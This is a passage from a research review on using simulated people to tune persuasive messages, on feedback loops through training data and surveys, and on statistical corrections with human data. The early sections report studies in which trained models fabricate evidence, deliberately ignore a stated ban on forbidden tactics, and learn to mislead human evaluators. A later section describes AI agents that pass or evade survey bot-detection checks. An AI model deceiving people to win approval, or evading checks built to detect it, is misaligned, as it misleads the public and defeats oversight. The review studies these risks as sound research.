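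The juror's instructions probably explain much of this. The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". The juror therefore had no reason to doubt the video, and there was no defense lawyer to object. The experiment shows what training can do when the audience can't check facts, but it is a poor guide to how often such lies would work on people.

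Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. When asked whether claims they had invented were true, later versions of the models were worse at recognizing the fabrications, especially when asked during the trial. But after the models were trained to spot fabrications almost perfectly, they still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

The most effective remedy had three parts:

- a prompt that listed 31 acceptable tactics and 11 forbidden ones, such as inventing evidence or telling the juror what to believe
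- further training on 614 honest performances by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini
- a penalty of 0.3 for each forbidden tactic the prosecutor used, on the same scale as the juror's probability of guilt

The effect of the first two parts did not last without the third. When only the juror's belief counted, the models soon went back to forbidden tactics, sometimes after noting the prohibition in their reasoning. With all three parts, the smaller model used forbidden tactics 72% less and the larger one 61% less. Their persuasiveness still improved, by 31% and 48.5% respectively, compared with about 76% and 132% in the runs with no safeguards, though those runs had different starting points. Avoiding forbidden tactics therefore seems to have eliminated more than half of the possible gain. The penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, which includes fabrication.

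All of these results rely on simulated jurors, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. The model that played the juror also decided the penalties and counted the forbidden tactics, so the prosecutor may have partly learned to use tactics that this model fails to detect. Two checks make this less likely to explain the whole improvement. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts on 30 trials, and the trade-off looked similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror instead.

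Training a model to succeed does not always make it lie more. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning made no clear difference to how often a model lied. Another form of training, which graded the deception itself, could make the model's lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent, a change that counting lies alone would miss.

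### Would a real audience teach the same lesson?

Real people also buy things because of exaggerated claims and vote for politicians who mislead them. Defenders of simulation can therefore argue that the problem is rewarding approval, whether it comes from real or simulated people. Two studies that used real people's reactions largely support this argument.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about long passages. The reward came from a preference model trained on people's choices between chatbots' answers. After training, human evaluators with three minutes per question approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy barely improved. When the model was trained with a second reward, based on people's judgments of this kind of answer, evaluators accepted 65% of its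 wrong answers, up from 41%. The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested political persuasion on almost 77,000 British adults. They trained a model on 56,283 real conversations, without using personas, to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For chatbots built on Llama, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

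The false claims looked more like a by-product of persuasion than its cause. The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims, and chatbots that did this tended to get more of them wrong. When the researchers told one Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This fits El and Zou's human test, in which misrepresentation was too rare to explain why people preferred the tuned pitches.

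Replacing simulated approval with real approval would not remove deception, but a simulation can make it worse. A simulated shopper never opens the box and finds that the case isn't silicone, whereas a company that learned from real sales would eventually see returns and complaints. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication. Doudkin and colleagues also found that simulated people can be much easier to persuade, which may reward tactics that would fail with real people. None of these studies trained the same model on both kinds of audience, so they can't show how much of the deception comes from the simulation.

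### Why a better simulator can be more dangerous

Making simulated people more realistic reduces overfitting, but it can also make a search better at finding messages that mislead real people. In a hypothetical example, half of a town supports a congestion charge, and the council uses a simulator to choose between three leaflets.

| Leaflet | Support in a crude simulator | Support in an accurate simulator | Real support | Real support once people know the facts |
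|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the bus routes the charge will pay for | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Uses many polite phrases | 63% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Falsely says that residents won't pay | 57% | 60% | 60% | 45% |

The council wastes some paper on the polite leaflet if it uses the crude simulator, but the accurate one leads it to send the false leaflet, which works as predicted until the first bills arrive. The accurate simulator correctly predicted what residents would say, but the council used it only to find which leaflet would win the most support. A search could also favor a policy that hides its costs from the people who pay them, although none of the experiments in this section tuned a public policy.

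Today's simulated users may be harder to fool than real people in at least one way. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' replies to an assistant with simulated replies at the same point in the conversation. When the assistant had endorsed a user's mistaken view, the main simulator, which ran on a GPT model, disputed the endorsement 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. When the endorsed view was correct, the figures were 16% and 7%. In effect, the simulator was checking facts instead of playing a user who believed the claim.

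If developers corrected this fault, the simulated users would object less often to falsehoods, and an assistant in training would lose less by agreeing with them. This is an inference from Huang's results, which come from conversations, not training. Those results also rely on a language model to classify views as mistaken, and the comparison leaves out real users who simply left.

Realistic populations would also include more people like Williams and colleagues' vulnerable 2%, and newer simulators reveal more about what influences each person. *MIMESIS* learned partly from people's reports of their thoughts while talking to an assistant. It generates a private thought before each reply, and a second model turns these thoughts into coaching notes for the agent in training. These notes could teach an assistant to notice needs that users don't mention, but they could equally teach a sales agent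 to notice users' insecurities. *MIMESIS* warns that a higher reward does not guarantee a benefit to users, especially in persuasion tasks.

Other developers of realistic simulators have given similar warnings. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) warns that realistic simulated users could make deceptive systems more convincing. *HumanLLM* (2026) trains models to reproduce human biases, including deference to authority and conformity, and advises against using them for political messaging. Neither paper measures such misuse. To measure the danger, researchers would have to train the same persuader on a crude simulator and on an accurate one, then compare how badly each misled real people.

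Companies that provide models can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. El and Zou still ran the election experiment on Qwen and Llama, which are open-weight models that anyone can download and train.

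## Feedback from simulations into training data and public opinion

Once published, a simulated poll or a slogan tuned on simulated people can change the text that the next simulator learns from, or the opinions that simulators are supposed to predict. Language models also fill in some of the online surveys that researchers use to correct simulators. Each of these routes could create a feedback loop in which one simulation's errors affect the next.

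### Simulators that learn from simulated answers

The data loop runs through the text that developers collect to train models.

1. Someone simulates a population and uses it to choose messages.
2. The simulated answers and the winning messages appear online.
3. A developer collects them with the rest of the web and trains a new model.
4. Someone builds the next simulator on that model and tunes new messages against it.

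The best-known danger in such loops is *model collapse*, in which models trained on other models' output get worse with each generation. Shumailov and colleagues popularized the term in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). According to a summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), they showed that careless training on generated text narrows a model's behavior and makes rare events disappear. A simulated public could lose people with unusual opinions in this way.

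The simplest case needs only a bell curve. Suppose residents' feelings about a congestion charge follow one. A crude simulator takes 100 residents' answers, calculates their mean and variance, and generates new answers from the bell curve that fits them. The next simulator does the same with 100 of the generated answers, and so on. A sample always lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so each calculated variance comes out a little too small. On average it shrinks by 1% per round:

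expected variance after t rounds = 0.99^t × original variance.

After 50 rounds, about 61% of the original variance is left. If the mean has not moved, only 1% of simulated residents are then more than two original standard deviations from it, compared with 4.6% of real ones. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.6 original standard deviations. Statisticians usually correct the variance by dividing by 99 instead of 100. This keeps the average variance across runs steady, but only because the variance grows a lot in a few runs. In a typical run it still falls to about 60%.

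### Keeping real answers in the mix

The calculation assumes that each simulator learns only from the one before it. Developers can also keep real data in the training mix, and the usual reply is that this largely prevents collapse. The same calculation shows how much difference the real data makes.

| What each new simulator learns from | Expected variance after 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
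| 100 answers from the previous simulator | 61% | 0% |
| 99 of those and 1 new answer from a real person | 74% | 66% |
| 90 of those and 10 new answers from real people | 95% | 95% |
| The first 100 real answers and all the simulated ones since | 98% | 98% |

The last row is the most encouraging because it requires no new interviews, but it relies on old answers. If the town has turned against the charge since those answers were collected, the simulator will still show the right amount of disagreement, but its average opinion will be out of date.

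Research on larger models supports the same conclusion but is less reassuring about small amounts of real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that enough human data prevents collapse but small, fixed shares do not, and aims to calculate how much is needed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, that larger models are more prone to it, and that recovery is then nearly impossible. The bell curve, by contrast, regains its width when real answers are added.

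*Context Collapse* also describes a much more pessimistic result: as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. By contrast, *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a new paper on repeatedly fitting a bell curve, titled *Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes*. This is mathematically possible. If each simulator draws twice as many answers as the one before, starting from 100, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of its original value, even with no real answers after the first round.

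Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Many researchers use it for a decline that continues until the model is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) applies it to any model that does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A simulator could meet the second definition for years and still be good enough to sell.

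Developers also have trouble telling which row of the table applies to them. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse give no procedure for deciding whether an unlabeled collection of text is contaminated.

The bell curve leaves out selection, which matters for simulated publics because campaigns publish the slogans a simulator rated highest rather than a random sample of what it generates. Those slogans are disproportionately the ones it overrated. If a simulator overrates "hard-working families", thousands of leaflets will contain the phrase, and the next model may learn to associate it with popular proposals. Real data would dilute the error only if they included evidence of how voters reacted.

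On obscure questions, there may also be few real polls to compare with simulated figures. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, notes that rising costs have left some states and localities without reliable polls. If the only published figure on a local issue came from a simulation, a later model could learn it as a fact. Testing a simulator built on that model against the same figure would then involve leakage, because the simulator could score well by repeating the earlier simulation's result.

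These effects on simulators are inferences. Simulated people already vary too little, but this could come from ordinary training, so it isn't evidence that simulators have been learning from one another.

### AI-written answers in online surveys

The panel loop affects the human data that are supposed to keep simulators honest.

1. People who earn money from online surveys let an AI agent answer them, or get help from a chatbot.
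2. Researchers treat the answers as human and use them to train, correct or test a simulator.
3. The simulator seems more accurate than it is, because part of the "human" data came from a similar model.
4. Better simulators make the next fake respondents more convincing.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested an AI agent that took surveys as an invented American. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions survey companies use to catch careless people and simple bots. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential race, each with about 1,600 respondents, between 10 and 52 such agents instructed to favor one side could have changed which candidate was ahead. The agent could also infer what an experiment was testing and give answers that supported the hypothesis.

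People have a financial motive to use AI to answer surveys. Pew Research Center gives the example of five AI accounts that each take 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, which could bring in $30,000 a month. This threatens *opt-in* surveys, which anyone can join. Pew chooses the members of its own panel at random, gives each member one account and sends them fewer than two surveys a month on average, so cheating on that scale isn't possible.

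In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey is much easier than staying on a survey platform, where an agent would also need a credible account history and have to pass checks on its device and its behavior across many surveys. They add that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can check the central claims (though releasing it would also help fraudsters). One of them works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

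The dispute is partly about how common the problem is, which two groups have measured. A Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. It also flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but these looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of chatbots. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

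*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) provides better evidence because Zhang, Walatka and colleagues first tried their tests on 211 people they met in person. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed and AI agents often failed. Some checked for unnatural typing, and others hid instructions in text that only software would read. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one.

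| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

Each platform supplied only 76 to 205 respondents, and the failure rate on Prolific was not clearly higher than in person. Some failures could have come from people who pasted in text. The tests can also miss sophisticated agents. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that evaded them every time, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. This cost will become less of a deterrent as models get cheaper.

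The suspected AI answers changed a result. Respondents who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than other respondents did (an average of 2.47 against 1.04). Removing those who failed from the Mechanical Turk sample lowered its average rating from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the in-person average.

People who get help from a chatbot are harder to count. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying and pasting doesn't prove that someone used AI, but it is far more common than the failures that Zhang and colleagues found on Prolific. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that answers written with AI help look human but carry a model's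 distortions. These distortions matter most for digital twins built from what people write about themselves, because the twin might then copy a chatbot's version of the person.

### Bogus people and bogus agreement

People were giving bogus answers to opt-in surveys long before AI agents could. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analyzes a November 2024 Pew survey of 11,114 American adults. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of four such trap questions. Only about 1% of the written answers looked AI-generated. Mercer cautions that subtler AI-generated answers may have gone undetected, and AI agents have improved greatly since 2024.

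Trap questions removed most of the respondents who said yes to almost everything. They would not have removed Westwood's agent, which never claimed to have done anything impossible, so a team relying on them would keep the agent's answers in its data.

Cleaning the data also made one estimate worse. Before screening, the survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, though Trump had won by about two points. Screening with trap questions turned the tie into a 3-point lead for Harris, and an automated screening service made it 6. The bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, which had hidden an excess of Harris voters among the genuine respondents. A simulator adjusted to match the unscreened survey would have come close to the right total because two unrelated errors canceled.

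How much would AI respondents distort a simulator? Suppose that real support for a congestion charge is 50%, that a simulator puts it at 60%, and that AI respondents answer as the simulator does. If they make up a share f of the panel, the panel will show

50 + 10f

percent support. With 6% AI respondents, the figure is 50.6%, and with 41% it is 54.1%. A team that adjusts its simulator to match the panel will be left with an error of 0.6 or 4.1 points and will see none at all.

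This error grows only if fake respondents make up a larger share of the panel, which could happen if better simulators help more of them get in. If their share stays the same and they switch to the corrected simulator, the next adjustment reduces the error from 4.1 points to 1.7. If they keep using the old simulator, the error stays at 4.1 points.

Estimates of treatment effects are more fragile. Suppose a leaflet moves people by 1 point and AI respondents by 10, a gap like the one in Doudkin and colleagues' experiment. A panel with 6% AI respondents will show an effect of 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 10, or about 1.5 points, which is about 50% more than the true effect. A campaign could therefore test its winning leaflet on a panel made up mostly of people and still get confirmation that comes partly from AI respondents.

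### Forecasts that change opinion

In the public loop, simulated opinion reaches people and changes what they think.

1. An organization publishes a simulated poll, or a politician privately relies on one.
2. Journalists repeat the figures, or the politician changes a message or a policy to suit them.
3. Real people respond by changing their opinions or behavior.
4. Later surveys and simulators pick up the change.

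*Performative prediction* occurs when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. If a poll shows that a congestion charge is popular, undecided residents may be persuaded that the charge is reasonable, which makes the forecast more accurate. The poll may also reduce its own accuracy by alarming opponents into campaigning harder.

Suppose a simulator always overstates current support by b = 10 points, and each published result moves opinion by k = 10% of the distance to the published figure. Real support starts at 50%, the simulator reports 60%, and support rises to 51%. If the change lasts, every new publication adds another k × b = 1 point. After ten, support has reached the 60% that the first simulation reported, and the first simulation looks prophetic. If residents instead keep returning to a settled view of 50%, the total shift levels off at

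k × b / (1 − k),

or about 1.1 points. Whether the public loop matters therefore depends on the size of k and on how long the effect lasts, and neither has a published estimate for synthetic polls.

### "A Clear National Mandate"

The first two steps have happened. On March 19, 2026, Heartland Forward, a nonprofit in Arkansas, launched a campaign to halve deaths from pregnancy and childbirth in the United States. Its press release (Heartland Forward, 2026) said that 88% of Americans saw these deaths as a serious problem and called support for reform "A Clear National Mandate". Only a note near the end disclosed that the company Aaru had used "simulation-based polling".

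Heartland Forward's summary of results, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), also reports that nearly 60% of "respondents" had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth, or were close to someone who had. The respondents were software agents with no such experiences. At the end, the summary explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals, and claims that the method is not subject to problems such as bias.

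The same day, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) reported Aaru's finding that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. Axios later updated the story to identify Aaru as an AI simulation firm, according to an editor's note. The majority was only 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses, a margin smaller than the average error of the digital twins that Verasight tested.

Twelve days later, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) attributed the 88% figure to the nonprofit without mentioning simulation, although the original press release had included that qualification and an editor had already corrected one story.

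The conclusion may well have been right. Axios' *Poll* (2026) describes a poll of 1,001 real voters that the same campaign commissioned in July. In that poll, 77% thought maternal health needed to improve, and 13 of 15 proposals had at least 80% support. The questions were different, so the poll can't confirm the 88% figure. It also can't show whether the earlier publicity had changed anyone's mind.

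There is also no evidence that the simulated poll changed policy. In May the federal health department, HHS, signed an agreement to work with Heartland Forward on maternal health. HHS didn't mention the poll when it announced the agreement, and governments have many other reasons to want to reduce maternal deaths.

Simulated answers can be even harder to notice when mixed with real ones. *AI polls are fake polls* reports that a pollster, the Public Sentiment Institute, added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 real people. If all respondents counted equally, a 10-point error among the agents would move the combined result by 2.3 points.

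### Politicians and synthetic voters

In the summer of 2026, an unknown outfit called Median Strategies released invented polls of two races. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass cited one in a post as a sign that her campaign was gaining momentum, then deleted the post after the hoax came out. AAPOR (2026), the American pollsters' association, says that at least one news outlet and some websites that collect polls also shared the figures. The polls were invented rather than simulated, so the episode shows only that numbers with no respondents behind them can enter a campaign.

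Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries about politicians who consult simulated voters and then repeat the results to the public. She told Karpas that this could create a shared reality with "artificiality" at its core, because political leaders help decide what the public thinks about. Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* describes an essay in which Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht similarly warn that simulated polls can influence public opinion instead of merely reporting it.

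Claudio Novelli, whose rules for political parties appeared in the opening section, told Karpas that language models imitate average people well but imitate outliers poorly, and that outliers often change other people's minds. A party that listened only to simulated voters might miss a new grievance until it had spread. Meanwhile, its leaders would not talk about the grievance, which could slow its spread or let a rival take up the subject. Nobody has tested either possibility.

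Stromer-Galley also concedes that focus groups of real people never captured opinion perfectly. Politicians have always relied on unrepresentative letters, friendly crowds and consultants' hunches. But these sources are biased in different ways. If rival parties and newspapers all consulted simulators built on the same few models, they could all make the same mistake at once.

### What it would take to observe a loop

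No published study appears to have followed any of the three loops all the way around.

| Loop | Observed so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Models get worse when they train repeatedly on generated data | A simulator that changed because of an earlier simulator's published output |
| Panel | AI agents can pass survey checks, and suspected AI answers have shifted a survey result | A simulator that is less accurate because of such answers |
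| Public | News stories have presented simulated answers as public opinion | A change in real opinion or policy as a result |

One experiment could test for all three. Researchers would pick 200 obscure policy questions, simulate the public's answers and ask a random sample of real people the same questions. They would then publish the simulated results for a random 100 of the questions and withhold the rest. A year later, they would ask a new random sample and build a new simulator on a model trained in the meantime.

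Suppose that at the start real support averaged 50% and simulated support 60% in both halves. The second round might look like this.

| Average support a year later | Results published | Results withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 51% | 50% |
| New simulator | 59% | 56% |

Publication would then have raised real support by 1 point and simulated support by 3. One of those 3 points could reflect the real change in public opinion. The other 2 would be evidence that the new simulator had learned from its predecessor's answers. To include the panel loop, the researchers would also put the questions to an opt-in panel, correct two copies of the simulator, one with each set of human answers, and compare both copies with a further random sample. To show that the errors keep circulating, they would have to publish the new simulator's results and repeat the process.

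Developers rarely reveal what they train on, so a null result might only mean that nobody collected the published pages. Researchers could test the effect on training data faster by training two copies of an open-weight model, one with those pages and one without. The effect on public opinion is harder to study ethically, because the most realistic experiment would present simulated opinion to people as if it were real. Researchers could label the results as simulated, but people might then ignore them.

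## Using human data to correct and limit the optimization

A campaign can use a few hundred real answers to correct a simulator's estimate for a particular message, and to detect when its search has gone wrong. Real answers are expensive, so it matters where in the process the campaign uses them.

### Adding the average gap

Suppose a council simulates every resident of its city, and 62% of them approve of a leaflet about the congestion charge. It then shows the leaflet to 200 randomly chosen real residents, and 51% approve. Of the simulated versions of those 200 people, 60% approve, so the simulator is 9 points too high in this sample. Subtracting 9 points from the citywide figure gives an estimate of 53%.

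Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*:

estimate = average simulated answer for the whole population + average of (real answer − simulated answer) for the survey's respondents.

A biased simulator doesn't bias the result, because its bias raises the first term and lowers the second. Survey statisticians used this logic long before language models, as Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed using it in studies that combine people with language models. Their design treats human responses as the gold standard and the model's predictions only as extra information.

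The same calculation can start from the real answers. The 200 residents' simulated versions approved slightly less often than the simulated city did (60% against 62%), which suggests that the sample happened to include a few too many opponents. The council should therefore raise the 51% a little:

51 + λ × (62 − 60).

With λ = 1 this gives 53% again, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. The best λ depends on how well the simulation predicts which people really approve. With very many simulated answers, the best λ equals the correlation between real and simulated answers multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations (real to simulated). If the correlation is 0.2, as it is for digital twins on unfamiliar questions, and the standard deviations are about equal, the best λ is 0.2 and the estimate is 51.4%.

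In that case, giving the simulation full weight would make the council's estimate less precise than ignoring it. The variance of the gaps between real and simulated answers would be 1.6 times that of the real answers, so surveying 200 people would give only the precision of surveying 125 without the simulation.

### How much a simulation can add

Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that, with the best weight and unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with people alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. They also show that no other method that is right on average in large samples can give a lower-variance estimate from the same data when real and simulated answers are both yes or no.

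| Correlation between real and simulated answers | What 200 real people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 people |
| 0.5 | 267 people |
| 0.7 | 392 people |
| 0.9 | 1,053 people |

Measured gains are near the top of this table. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which gave an effective sample size of at most 11,275 human decisions. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers increased the effective sample size by about 7 to 12%, and language models increased it by less. Gains were generally smaller for opinion questions than for health questions.

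Small samples are another problem, because the team also has to estimate λ from the same few people. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) combined 100 to 500 human judgments with a language model's preferences, which were only weakly related to people's. The standard method helped very little, but a version that first learned where the model tended to agree with people did much better.

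Even when predictions are cheap, the best design still spends most of the budget on people. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives an example with a $5,000 budget, where each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The best design spends $4,850 on 970 people and $150 on predictions. Its expected standard error is 28% smaller than that of a study with 1,000 people and no predictions, but this figure is based on invented predictions whose correlations with the real answers are roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

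In an experiment comparing two leaflets, a simulator's usefulness for reducing noise depends on how well its predictions correlate with human responses among people who read the same leaflet. A simulator that correctly predicts that drivers tend to oppose the charge can reduce the noise even if it can't predict which leaflet works better.

The method corrects the simulator's errors but not the sample's. If the 200 residents came from a panel that few night workers join, or that AI agents have entered, the corrected figure will be skewed in the same way. The simulator also must not have been trained on those residents' answers, because the method would then underestimate its errors for everyone else.

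### A correction applies to one message

Suppose the council keeps tuning the leaflet until its simulated approval reaches 80%. The old 9-point correction, which would give 71%, may now be too small, because most of the extra points may come from the simulator's quirks. The council shows the new leaflet to another 200 residents. If 54% of them approve, compared with 79% of their simulated versions, the gap is 25 points and the corrected estimate is 80 − 25 = 55%.

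*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) makes the general point that a team must validate each procedure and use, and can't infer validity from how capable the model is. Optimization changes the use whenever it produces a new kind of candidate.

The optimizer's curse also affects corrected estimates. If the council used data from 200 people per leaflet to correct its estimates for ten equally good leaflets, then picked the leaflet with the highest estimate, that estimate would be about 5 points too high on average. The council needs to test the chosen leaflet on new people to find out how good it is.

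### Validating before or after

Most teams do something less formal. They show that simulated and real answers agree in some studies, then rely on simulated answers in others. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this *heuristic validation* and argue that it can't support firm conclusions, however good the agreement. Treating simulated answers as real ones would require two things:

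1. There must be no leakage from the studies that the team uses to test the model.
2. The model's errors must not be related to whatever the study compares.

The second condition is harder to meet, because even small errors distort a comparison if they favor one side. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labeled 90% of items correctly, yet an estimate based on its labels was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such errors, a team would need the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

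They prefer calibration, their term for methods like prediction-powered inference, because its assumptions are explicit and its estimates hold up even when the model is biased. But they also note that once a team has surveyed enough people to measure the gap reliably, it may find that those people would have been enough without the model.

They see a better case for *simulate-then-validate* in early exploration, in which a team simulates many options and tests the most promising ones on people. Good ideas are rare, and pilot studies on people are often too small to find them, while a simulation can screen far more options.

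Real effects are usually small, so even a slight bias produces many false leads. In Cui and colleagues' replications of psychology experiments, models reproduced up to about four fifths of the main effects. But Hullman and colleagues point out that the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A screen that let through four fifths of all ideas, good or bad, would be useless. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect may work better, but nobody knows how coarse such rankings are. Hullman and colleagues suggest that labs publish how they used simulations to choose their studies, along with the human results, so that others can work out how coarse the rankings are.

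Simulated people can also help prepare the human test, even if their answers are inaccurate. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, a system by Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), gives a draft questionnaire to 50 personas and analyzes the reasoning the model generates before each answer. If the personas interpret a question in incompatible ways, the question is probably ambiguous. Twelve researchers tried the system on their own studies, and its criticisms often matched problems that they otherwise found only through pilots or interviews with people.

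### Two cheap quality checks

Very little human data is enough to rule out some bad simulators. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two checks in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* and test them on nine models. The models answered as a man, a woman or an average person, and rated how much various claims could harm particular groups on a six-point scale.

The first check is for logical consistency. If simulated men give a claim an average rating of 2 and simulated women give it 4, the average person can't give it 5. A stricter version tests whether one fixed mix of men and women could explain the average ratings for every claim on a topic. The researchers report that, of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, only 12 were compatible with the average falling between the two groups on at least 80% of claims, and 19 passed the stricter version.

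The second check compares the simulated groups with expectations drawn from experts or a small survey. Men and women should agree that "a circle is round" is a harmless claim but differ on some claims about abortion. No model met both expectations.

Neumann and colleagues fine-tuned an older model on human ratings of 40 claims. Its gender gaps then matched people's on every topic tested, but its average ratings became less consistent on the easier version of the first check.

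A simulator that fails these checks is probably not worth a larger study, so the checks can save a team that expense. Passing them is only weak evidence of how accurately the simulator will score messages the team has optimized against it. The team could therefore repeat the first check on the messages that score highest.

### Limits on the search

Developers have several ways to keep a search from exploiting a simulator. They address different errors.

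| Limit | Error it reduces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Overrating of extreme candidates | Errors close to the starting point |
| A penalty for moving far from the start | The same | Small changes with large effects |
| Several different simulators | Quirks of a single model | Bias that all the models share |
| A simulator held back for testing | Overfitting to the simulator used for tuning | Bias that both simulators share |
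| A simulator trained on human data | Known differences between models and people | Candidates unlike those in the data |
| Repeated tests on people | Any large gap between simulated and real answers | Small declines, and harm that people don't notice |

A developer can't tell from the simulated value when to stop optimizing, because it usually keeps rising after the true value has peaked. Penalties typically use the KL distance from the original model, which has little to do with how a text affects people, so a false sentence that the original model would often have written is barely penalized.

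Averaging several simulators reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, and half of the variance is common to all of them. Averaging five simulators lowers the standard deviation to 4.6 points, but adding more can't bring it below 4.2.

Neumann and colleagues' results show how large a shared error can be. Six of their models, from four companies, understated the difference between women's and men's ratings on all four divisive topics. For claims about abortion, they understated it by 1.2 to 1.9 points on a six-point scale. Averaging the six models would still leave an error of about 1.5 points, and their agreement would make the result look trustworthy.

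A held-out simulator gives a fairer test than the one used for tuning. In *MIMESIS*, assistants trained against the paper's simulator did better with all nine held-out simulated users than assistants trained against GPT-5.5. Developers can hold back judges too, as Suh and colleagues did for some of their tests. But a held-out simulator is an independent test only while nobody uses its results to choose between versions. A team that keeps revising a slogan until it passes is optimizing against that simulator too.

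Training the simulator on human data can improve transfer to real people, as the experiments with writing assistants and with hints for spotting AI text showed. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier example from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Agents trained only with one another can settle on conventions that humans don't understand, while an agent trained with a model of human play coordinated well with real people. But the game's rules stay the same, while a search for new messages can quickly move beyond the human data used to train the simulator.

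Only new human tests can reveal a bias that every available simulator shares. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users. After each round of optimization, a team could test the current best candidates on people and add their answers to the simulator's training data before continuing. With 200 people per test, though, the team could distinguish a fall in approval between two rounds from chance only if it was about 10 points or more. And if people like a misleading message, training on their approval will make the simulator rate that message more highly.

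### Rules for political parties

The rules for parties in *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) bar them from using simulated groups to learn how voters make sense of politics, because simulated people tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and lose minority views. When a party uses simulations to compare messages, the evidence it needs depends on the stakes.

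| Stakes | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | A rough shortlist | Personas, with or without data about real voters |
| Real but reversible decisions | Scheduling, or drafting answers to common questions | A simulation built on data about real voters, ideally with a quick human correction |
| High stakes | Paid advertising and targeting | A simulation corrected by people, then a test on real people before launch |

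They illustrate this with an invented campaign with three messages. Simulated swing voters rank message A first and B second. Three groups of real voters then raise doubts about A that the simulation missed and respond more strongly to B. The campaign picks B, uses simulated attacks from an opponent to find its weak points, revises it, and tests it on a final group of real people.

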